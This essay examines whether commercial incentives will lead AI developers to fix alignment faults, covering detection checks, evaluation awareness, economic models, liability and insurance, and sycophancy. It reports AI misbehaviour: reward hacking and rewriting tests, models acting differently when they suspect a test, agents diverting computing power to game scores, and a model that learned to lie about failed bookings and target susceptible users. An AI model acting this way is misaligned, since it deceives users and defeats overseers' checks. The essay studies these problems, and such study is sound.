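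Wentworth's last and most basic objection comes from Paul Christiano. One can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because his vote shows whether the method worked. But no such result shows whether one has helped Bob work out if he *should* vote for her. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Customer satisfaction is likewise a poor guide for developers to whether an AI adviser has helped customers reach the truth.

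A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth divides possible futures too sharply into those where iteration works and those where it fails. Techniques such as human feedback fix some problems and hide others. They could gradually improve the chances of success, and the question would be whether the improvement is enough for survival.

Wentworth replied that companies would do this kind of work anyway, since "Customers see problems in their AI products, and companies are incentivized to fix them". So he accepts much of the six-step argument for problems that people can easily notice. But he put the probability that relying on iteration would fail for AGI at close to 1. The commenter pointed out that Christiano, whom Wentworth had quoted at length, considered the measurement problem much less serious than Wentworth did.

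The commenter is right about the probability. Wentworth's examples show that feedback can fail in several ways, but not that it nearly always will. Even if success is a matter of degree, though, a disproportionate number of the failures that developers miss are ones that look like success, so a developer could catch 99 per cent of faults and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

Wentworth returned to the subject in comments on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, which considers whether an extremely careful team could gradually make an AI system accept correction more reliably. The essay puts the chance of success at roughly 11 per cent, by multiplying a 75 per cent chance of avoiding disaster from a sudden jump in ability, a 50 per cent chance of avoiding it from deception and a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it from confusion about the goal. Wentworth doubted that good behaviour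 in training would reveal much about what went on inside the system. He accepted that market feedback can work when a reasonable share of consumers can recognise problems. Many buyers of coding assistants can, but far fewer people could recognise a subtle flaw in an alignment study, and most of them already work in the field.

### Bowman's bumpers

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful about detection. His *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which the child aims badly but bumpers along the gutters keep the ball on course. Developers could similarly train a model as well as they know how, then use many methods to look for signs of misalignment. If they found anything alarming, they would look for the probable cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

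The checks would include examining the model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model after release. Bowman thinks that no single method would be reliable enough, but that about half a dozen good ones could catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible system of roughly human ability. If six checks each have an even chance of missing a fault, all six will miss it one time in 64 if they are independent, but half the time if they all fail for the same reason. Bowman therefore asks for checks that are largely independent.

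He gives a modest example from Anthropic's own work. Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found reward hacking in coding tasks, and partly corrected it by adjusting the training. He also writes that there had been essentially no clear case of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release could not have caught. This is encouraging, but a fault that every method missed would not have been counted.

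Bowman's plan relies mainly on checks before release, with monitoring afterwards as a backup. It therefore depends less than the six-step argument on customers noticing faults. It still needs developers who are willing to pay for the checks and repeat expensive training, which commercial competition may make difficult.

Bowman acknowledges that every round of testing and retraining selects, to some degree, for models that pass the checks. A model that eventually passes may be aligned, or it may have faults the checks don't catch. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent checks might safely repeat the process thousands of times, while one with two or three could go wrong after a handful. Some warning signs will also be ambiguous, since tests can't always distinguish a mistake from a deliberate pattern. He expects the approach to become less reliable once systems are much better than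 people at reasoning about AI safety.

### When a model recognises a test

Several checks can also fail together if a model recognises that it is probably being tested and changes its behaviour. This recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, makes good test results harder to interpret and gives developers another reason to study real use.

Models can easily identify ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests and 5.38 per cent of those from real use. It relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions. But a model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it while working. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases,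 depending on the group of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) adds that a model may internally distinguish tests from real use without changing its behaviour.

The usual worry is that models behave better in tests than in use. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and less when researchers added it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models' safety in chat and in controlling robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the cases where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. This is weaker evidence than Hobbhahn's because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

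OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published results for six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings. They compared each model's test results with its behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of real work in Codex. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

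The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When they correctly guessed that it concerned respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.1 per cent overall. When they guessed that it concerned resistance to prompt injection, in which somebody plants malicious instructions in material that a model reads, the rate was only 22.8 per cent. A model that took the warning for a planted instruction would have reason to ignore it.

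The matches between test and real cases were approximate, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result makes it hard to correct test scores by a standard amount, because a model's awareness of being tested can raise or lower its score. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, similarly warns that agents may take more risks if they think their performance is being assessed, and may refuse harmless work if they suspect a safety test. Test scores still have some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

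How often a model mentions being tested is an uncertain guide to how often it recognises a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found such remarks in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned fewer of those it recognised. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

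One response is to make tests out of real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations between people and an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a newer model write a replacement. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, close to its rate for real ones. The researchers concluded afterwards that the method would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The method lets a developer find some of a new model's faults before customers encounter them, which leaves more time to fix them.

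Its forecasts are less impressive. When the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering could reduce. They are less confident about dangers that come with a new model's abilities, because conversations with older models may never reveal them.

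## What failures cost developers

A developer that knows about a fault may still leave it alone. The fourth step of the argument is that faults cost developers something, and for repairs to follow, they must cost more than the repairs do. A company that cares only about profit will pay for a fix when:

*C* < *s* × *H* + *R*

Here *C* is the cost of the fix, including any delay to a release, and *H* is the harm the fix would prevent on average. The developer bears a share *s* of that harm through damages, fines or its own wasted time. *R* is the profit on the sales the fix would protect.

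A fix that costs 20 million dollars and prevents 100 million dollars of harm is worthwhile for society. But if the developer bears only 10 per cent of the harm and loses no sales, it would be spending 20 million dollars to save 10 million.

| Developer's share of the harm | Profit on sales protected | Developer's total gain | Worth 20 million dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10 million | No |
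| 10% | 15 million | 25 million | Yes |
| 25% | None | 25 million | Yes |
| 10% | Minus 5 million | 5 million | No |

The last row shows a fault that customers like, such as flattery, so fixing it drives some of them away. The harm is $100 million in every row, so its size alone doesn't determine what the developer will do.

There is also a limit to what a company can lose. If it is worth *W*, a disaster that does harm *L* with probability *p* costs its owners at most:

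*p* × min(*sL*, *W*)

If a company worth $500 billion has a system with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. Even if the law made the company pay for everything, its owners' expected loss would be only $500 million, because they can't lose more than the company is worth, however large the damage. A fix that cost $2 billion would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the owners.

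The people who run AI companies have other motives, including their own survival. But the claim is that ordinary commerce will lead developers to solve alignment, so the argument has to hold for a company that responds mainly to profit.

### Why unreliable AI sells badly

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make the optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to be the main reason people keep control of AI systems, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

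Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a system that lacked common sense would fail long before it could do great harm.

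Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is that organisations have been slow to adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave once it is in use.

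Hospitals did adopt a complex model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis. It seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This supports the claim that unreliable AI disappoints its buyers, but the hospitals' caution did not protect them, because they were already using the model when its weakness became apparent.

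Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, sees a similar incentive in chatbots. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he discusses hallucinations, which are invented claims that a language model presents as facts. They discourage financial companies from using AI in their main business, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Trout therefore expects competition to produce a good deal of safety work on frequent faults that hurt customers, though he finds it hard to separate such work from improving the product.

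He does not expect the same for rare catastrophes. A developer that reduces the chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 has made its product much safer, but customers are unlikely to notice. The work also competes for money and staff with improvements that they would notice immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot fails in a way that its owner can see. A system that did good work until it had enough authority to do otherwise would pass the same trials, and its owner would trust it more after each success. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility but consider deception an engineering problem that developers can address during development and use. They may be right, but that depends on whether developers can detect the deception. Customers can't reward a developer for removing a fault that neither they nor the developer has found.

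### How much safety customers will pay for

Most customers adapt a model before using it. A travel agency, for example, might pay a developer for access to a model and adapt it to answer questions about cancelled bookings. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers first. Whether the developer has any reason to prevent this depends on what the agency will pay for a safer model.

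Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds an economic model of this arrangement, with one developer and several competing customers. Both the developer and its customers can collect examples and use them to train the system to behave safely. Each customer's cost per unit of output is:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^β

The first term, *a*, is the cost that no amount of safety training can remove. The second term is the avoidable cost of accidents, which falls as the number of safety examples, *n*, rises. The exponent β measures how easily the system learns from those examples. If β is 1 and *b* is 100, the avoidable cost is 10 after ten examples and 1 after a hundred, so the first ten examples reduce it far more than the next ninety.

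A customer stops buying examples when the next one would cost more than it saves. If *A* measures how strongly the customer's profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of an example, the best number is:

*k* = (β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

When β is 1, the number of examples the customer buys grows with the square root of the cost of an accident. If accidents become four times as expensive, the customer buys only twice as many examples, which halves the number of avoidable accidents. Some accidents always remain, because preventing them all would cost more than it saves. In this model, market pressure makes systems safer but gives nobody a reason to solve the problem completely.

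Competition among the customers makes them spend more on safety. A travel agency that cuts its accident costs can take business from its rivals, so it gains more than the industry as a whole does. Suppose five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and β is again 1. By Tsoy's formulas, they would aim for about 1.9 times as many safety examples as would maximise the industry's total profit. But adding more agencies can reduce what each one spends, since each has less profit to protect.

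The developer's incentive is weaker. In the economic model, accidents don't hurt its reputation, but it can charge more for a safer system. One improvement benefits every customer, so the potential reward is large. But the developer has to bargain with its customers over fees and gets only part of what the improvement is worth to them. Suppose it gets half, customers pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, and the value of the developer's examples to a customer grows with the square root of the number of examples. The developer would then collect only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry.

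In this case the total amount of safety stays the same, because customers do the safety work that the developer doesn't. That may be good enough for a travel agency, which needs a chatbot that gives sound advice about bookings. But each customer corrects the system only for its own purposes. The underlying model keeps its faults, and the developer will use that model or its successor for AI research.

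Tsoy analyzes only smaller errors, not catastrophic risks. He also assumes that more safety training always reduces accidents. Wentworth's examples suggest that training can teach a system to make its faults harder to see, in which case more spending might increase the danger. Tsoy's model is therefore good reason to think that developers have some incentive to fix ordinary faults, but it can't show that they spend money on the right kind of fix.

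### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars provide a test of whether safety pays, because several companies with different attitudes to safety entered the same business. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four of them. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and had the best safety record, while Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse one. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax attitude to safety, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as test drivers.

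Waymo also did best commercially. Cruise lost its licence after a crash in October 2023, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, the company was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause both failures, and that losing its licence was a large part of why Cruise fell behind. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but they thought it too early to say how much its approach would hurt the company.

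Four companies are too few to settle the matter, since Waymo may have had better technology or more patient investors as well as a better attitude to safety. The Cruise case is still persuasive because the link between losing a licence and losing business is obvious. That link depended heavily on the authorities. A robotaxi company can't operate without permission to use the roads, so a regulator was able to turn Cruise's poor safety into an immediate loss of revenue, which made *R* very large in the condition above.

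A car crash also has a time, a place and a victim, and investigators can usually tell which car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media. Critics blame many social ills on the algorithms that choose what people see, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do. Companies therefore suffer less for that harm, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on such algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that market forces were arguably not enough to align the companies' revenue with the good of society.

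Alignment failures will vary in the same way. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the harm is immediate and easy to trace, as in a crash. But when a research assistant makes an alignment method look slightly better than it is, the harm is gradual and other causes could explain it, as with social media. Regulators are unlikely to hear about the mistake if the company using the assistant also developed it.

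### Competition among imperfect providers

Customers might do well even if no developer solves alignment, provided that different developers' systems have different faults. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) works out when this is possible.

They imagine a doctor who asks several AI advisers which drug to prescribe. Each adviser comes from a drug company and cares about the patient but also prefers its own company's product. Suppose drug X would benefit the patient by 0.5 and drug Y by 0.6, and each adviser adds 0.3 to the value it places on its own company's drug.

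| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value to X's adviser | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value to Y's adviser | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two advisers | 0.65 | 0.75 |

X's adviser favours the worse drug, and Y's adviser greatly exaggerates the better drug's advantage. But their average puts drug Y ahead by 0.1, which is exactly its advantage for the patient. The biases cancel out because each drug has one maker.

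The general condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' goals must come close to the user's own. If *U*ᵢ is how much adviser *i* values an outcome and *u* is how much the user values it, there must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that in every situation:

| Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c* − *u* | ≤ ε

where ε is a small error. Mathematicians would say that the user's goals lie close to the convex hull of the advisers' goals. No single adviser has to be trustworthy. The condition is also easier to meet with a larger and more varied group of advisers.

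Collina and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser. In one version, the user consults every adviser before deciding. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best choice, she will also find it with the imperfect ones, as long as each developer is doing the best it can for itself given what the others do. In another version, she tries all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best, much as a company chooses a supplier. This second result requires fewer assumptions about what the user and the advisers know.

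They also tested how easily the condition might hold. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's moral views, had a language model rephrase it in 100 ways, and used each version to make a slightly different AI judge of 1,000 ethical scenarios. A combination of the judges matched the original prompt's judgments much better than the best single judge did. They found the same with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls. But the errors in the first two tests came from rewording one prompt, so those errors were more likely to cancel out than errors that developers make for similar reasons.

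Shared faults are the main problem for this theory. If both drug advisers gave an extra 0.3 to any treatment that concealed side effects, averaging their goals would leave the whole bias in place. Developers train their systems on similar data with similar methods, and often reward similar things. If they all reward passing tests, their coding assistants may all learn to rewrite the tests.

The user must also be able to judge the results. A company can't reliably choose the assistant that serves it best if a faked test can make the worst one look like the best. Even when competition works perfectly, it rewards developers for serving their users, some of whom may be fraudsters.

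### When agents waste computing power

Market prices might also affect how a misaligned agent behaves, even if nobody repairs it. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, explores this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). The paper gives his own views, not the bank's.

He imagines firms that let AI agents decide how to use their computing power. An agent puts some of it into useful work and may divert the rest, for example to passing a performance test without doing the job. The firm's owner knows that the agent has this tendency but can't directly control how it uses the computing power. The agent chooses the amount to divert, *b*, out of a total of *A*, so as to maximise:

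*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

The function *f* is the agent's score from the diverted computing power. Each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agent also values the firm's profit, perhaps because profit pays for its computing power. The fraction *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide disaster.

Prices discourage diversion. When agents divert more, the supply of useful AI work shrinks, so firms need fewer people to work alongside it and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit more reason to return to useful work.

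The risk of disaster has the opposite effect. In the model, a disaster becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more computing power, and it would destroy part of the firms' income but not the agents' scores. A higher risk therefore makes useful work less attractive compared with diversion, which leads to more diversion and raises the risk further.

Which effect is stronger can depend on what agents expect. In one of Pinter's examples, agents that expect little diversion divert about 3 per cent of their computing power. The same agents, with the same goals, divert about 87 per cent if they expect a lot. By his formula, the chance of disaster is about 14 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. The model also allows an outcome of about 35 per cent, but small changes in expectations would push agents away from it.

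Pinter chose these numbers to show that two very different outcomes are possible, and the disaster in his example destroys 99 per cent of production. To get more plausible numbers, he asked Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models for estimates. Each of the 12 sets of central estimates produced only one outcome, with agents diverting between 1 and 7 per cent of their computing power and a chance of disaster between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Pinter points out, the low level of diversion came largely from the chatbots' own estimates. In two of the 36 further scenarios they supplied, the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 per cent.

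In the model, the cost of failures can be a misleading measure of alignment. An agent that cares only a little about its score may divert nothing, because it gains more from useful work. Its goals are still misaligned, but its owner loses nothing and has no reason to correct them. At some of these low levels of concern for its score, the same agent would divert heavily if it expected other agents to, and its owner could then face large losses without any change in the agent itself.

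Pinter also shows why owners may let the danger grow. Each firm counts the profit from buying more computing power for its agents but treats the risk to the whole economy as fixed, because its own purchase hardly changes that risk. In his basic model, firms together may buy too much. Owners can pay for checks that reduce diversion, but if every firm does this, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. Shifting money from extra computing power to checks works better, but firms have to do it together.

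The result depends heavily on assuming that agents care about their firm's profit. Lower wages wouldn't restrain an agent that cared only about its score. Pinter also leaves out competition among AI developers, and suggests that being able to switch to a better-behaved model could be another source of discipline. Adding this would bring his theory closer to the six-step argument.

### Harm to outsiders and the pressure to hurry

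When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company that had not hired them. Harm of this kind is an externality, and it affects the developer only through the courts, regulators or its reputation.

Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, takes a long time to appear or is hard to trace to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, includes such harm among the market failures that weaken the incentive to invest in safety.

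A catastrophe would make this problem extreme. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, quotes one who thinks developers could make trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy. If the same AI led to human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them liable. The anonymous expert expects this to push every developer to hurry and spend too little on safety, and adds that every developer puts the other developers' employees in danger.

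Competition can discourage safety work even when the harm would eventually hurt the developer. A developer that delays a model for further tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers are each about to release an unsafe model, and either can pause to fix it. Pausing costs 5 million dollars. Every unsafe release costs each developer 15 million dollars, because it damages public trust in AI. A developer that pauses alone also loses 40 million dollars of business to its rival.

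| | Rival pauses | Rival doesn't pause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | Loses 5 million | Loses 60 million |
| Developer doesn't pause | Gains 25 million | Loses 30 million |

Both developers would be better off if both paused than if neither did. But each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Unsafe releases cost both companies money, which gives them an incentive to be safe, but in this example that incentive isn't strong enough to change what either does.

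The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* identifies the same difficulty and warns that developers may find it hard to commit to strict safety standards on their own. But it also says that companies releasing risky models may lose their users' trust, which could matter more over the long term than a temporary lead. The report found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it drew on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

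Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Customers found it hard to judge how safe a product was, and companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. They say this kind of competition ended once regulation made companies bear that cost themselves, and they expect the same to happen with AI. But the earlier industries had time to learn from their accidents, and AI developers may not have that time before recursive self-improvement.

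Anthropic's experience suggests that promises made by one company are fragile. In February 2026 the company removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such a pledge is easy to keep until the safeguards fall behind the models, which is when it would matter. The change is what one would expect if the pressure in the example above is real. It doesn't show that Anthropic lost interest in fixing ordinary faults, which its customers still have reason to demand.

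A developer may also get little advantage from solving a hard safety problem. Trout argues that fundamental research is expensive, requires money upfront and often helps competitors as much as the company that does it. Developers have extensively refined training with human feedback, which makes their products better. They have less reason to pay for a new approach to building safe systems if rivals can copy it.

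Trout cites reports of companies that rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them only after release, as evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question gave biased decisions by AI as an example of a safety problem, about as many wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that the experts were especially worried about neglect of rare disasters. However, the survey measured what experts wanted rather than what developers do, and the small change in wording could have affected the answers for other reasons.

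### Changing the developer's share

Governments can change this calculation by making developers bear more of the harm. In the first example, the fix becomes worthwhile for the developer once it bears more than 20 per cent of the harm. A law that made it liable for a quarter would be enough, even if the developer still lost no sales.

But companies can pass liability on to one another. According to Tsoy, if the law moved part of the existing liability from customers to the developer, the developer would charge higher fees and nobody would invest more in safety. Liability for harm that neither had previously paid for would usually make them spend more on safety. It would also reduce their profits, and if much of the harm could not be prevented, it could leave them with less reason to invest. A law therefore has the best chance of helping if it covers outsiders who would otherwise receive nothing,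 and harm that the companies know how to prevent.

Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. Insurance helps because an insurer can pay victims after the developer has run out of money. The insurer can also charge a careless developer higher premiums every year, whether or not a disaster happens, and the developer can lower them by being more careful.

Insurance can also give a company less reason to avoid a risk, because the insurer has taken it on. Trout thinks existing policies cover most of the small accidents AI has caused so far. They almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers therefore have the least insurance against the disasters they have the weakest incentives to prevent.

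He estimates that commercial insurers could cover a developer for at most about 20 billion dollars. In 2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but that many smaller AI companies could not. He doubts, however, that money alone would change much. He thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep 20 billion dollars in cash in case of an accident, and that the race for customers influences them more than the fear of bankruptcy.

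Trout therefore proposes that governments require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would set minimum safety standards and could pay for research that no developer would fund alone. Because the standards would apply to every developer, none would lose customers to a less careful rival by meeting them. Trout's employer could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. The proposal depends on the insurer being able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, which is difficult if even the developer can't be sure what its systems would do with more authority.

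No insurer could pay out after human extinction. Trout argues that work to prevent smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the largest, to the extent that both have the same causes. This is plausible for a system that is careless with dangerous tools, but less plausible for one that avoids causing any trouble until it is powerful enough to succeed, because its developer would make no claims before then and would pay the same premium as a safe company.

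## When users reward the wrong behaviour

Customers influence AI systems through what they approve of as well as what they refuse to buy. Developers train new models partly on users' approval, so a fault that users like can become more common with each round of feedback. The clearest example is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

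### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Reward signals then score answers the model writes itself, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

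A developer can measure what users like by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and training a second model to predict how people would rate any new answer. The developer can also use return visits, by rewarding the kinds of answers after which people tend to come back.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to put $10,000 of savings into a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer explains the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan.

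| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | 60 | 80 |
| People who go ahead and lose the money | 30 | 80 |
| Total loss in dollars | 300,000 | 800,000 |

The flattering answer gets 20 more good ratings but costs users half a million dollars more. Most users rate the answer within a minute and lose the money a year later, so the reward doesn't reflect the loss.

Other signals can hold flattery back. If graders who check for accuracy score the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, and *w* is the weight on users' ratings, the total reward is:

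reward = (1 − *w*) × graders' score + *w* × share of thumbs-up

| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Training makes honest answers more common when *w* is below 0.6 and flattering answers more common when it is above 0.6, so a modest change in the mixture can reverse what the model learns.

### An early experiment with simulated users

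In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and repeated the process with the updated version.

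Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users rated it poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through or to raise doubts about the trip. In another, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

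The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in this second setting susceptible to bad advice. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate answers. Training favours this because it earns more approval than honesty towards everyone. Suppose ordinary users approve of 90 per cent of honest replies and 10 per cent of harmful ones, while susceptible users approve of 20 per cent and 90 per cent respectively. A model that is honest with everyone would earn approval for 88.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 90 per cent for a model that gives harmful replies only to susceptible users.

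| Replies the model gives | Thumbs-up per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 886 |
| Harmful to everyone | 116 |
| Harmful only to the 20 susceptible users | 900 |

A developer watching the average would see approval rise from 88.6 to 90 per cent and might reasonably take this for an improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change either. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also used a stronger model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying about its errors to steering people away from booking, which is harder to catch.

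The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if one exists. The model kept targeting these users when their descriptions no longer called them gullible. But no real people took part, and the researchers had designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many people would do so in practice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

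A few months later, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o sycophantic with an update. The company had already updated the model several times since releasing it in ChatGPT in May 2024. The new update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, users' stored memories and more recent data. One change added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the ratings were probably one cause among several.

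OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it. The automated tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

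OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting five days could reach a great many people.

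OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account in May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release even when user trials went well. Until then, it had used tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

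The episode supports the six-step argument on detection and speed. Public use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company withdrew the model within days, with some damage to its reputation. But users' approval had also helped create the fault and get it through the final check. People liked the model when they rated single replies or compared two versions, but many objected after a few days' use, when they could also read about other people's experiences. The flattery was also crude and affected people generally. If the update had misled only the most dependent 2 per cent of users, far fewer people could have objected.

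### When users asked for GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received the new one. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had lost a tool their work depended on. Others missed a companion, and one of them wrote in a post that received 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

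Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that some had been cancelling their subscriptions, so the company risked losing revenue as well as goodwill. By 12 August, GPT-4o was available again to all paying customers.

The model remained available for six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If that figure covers all of ChatGPT's users, the share among paying customers, who alone could choose it, must have been higher. The company said the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies are.

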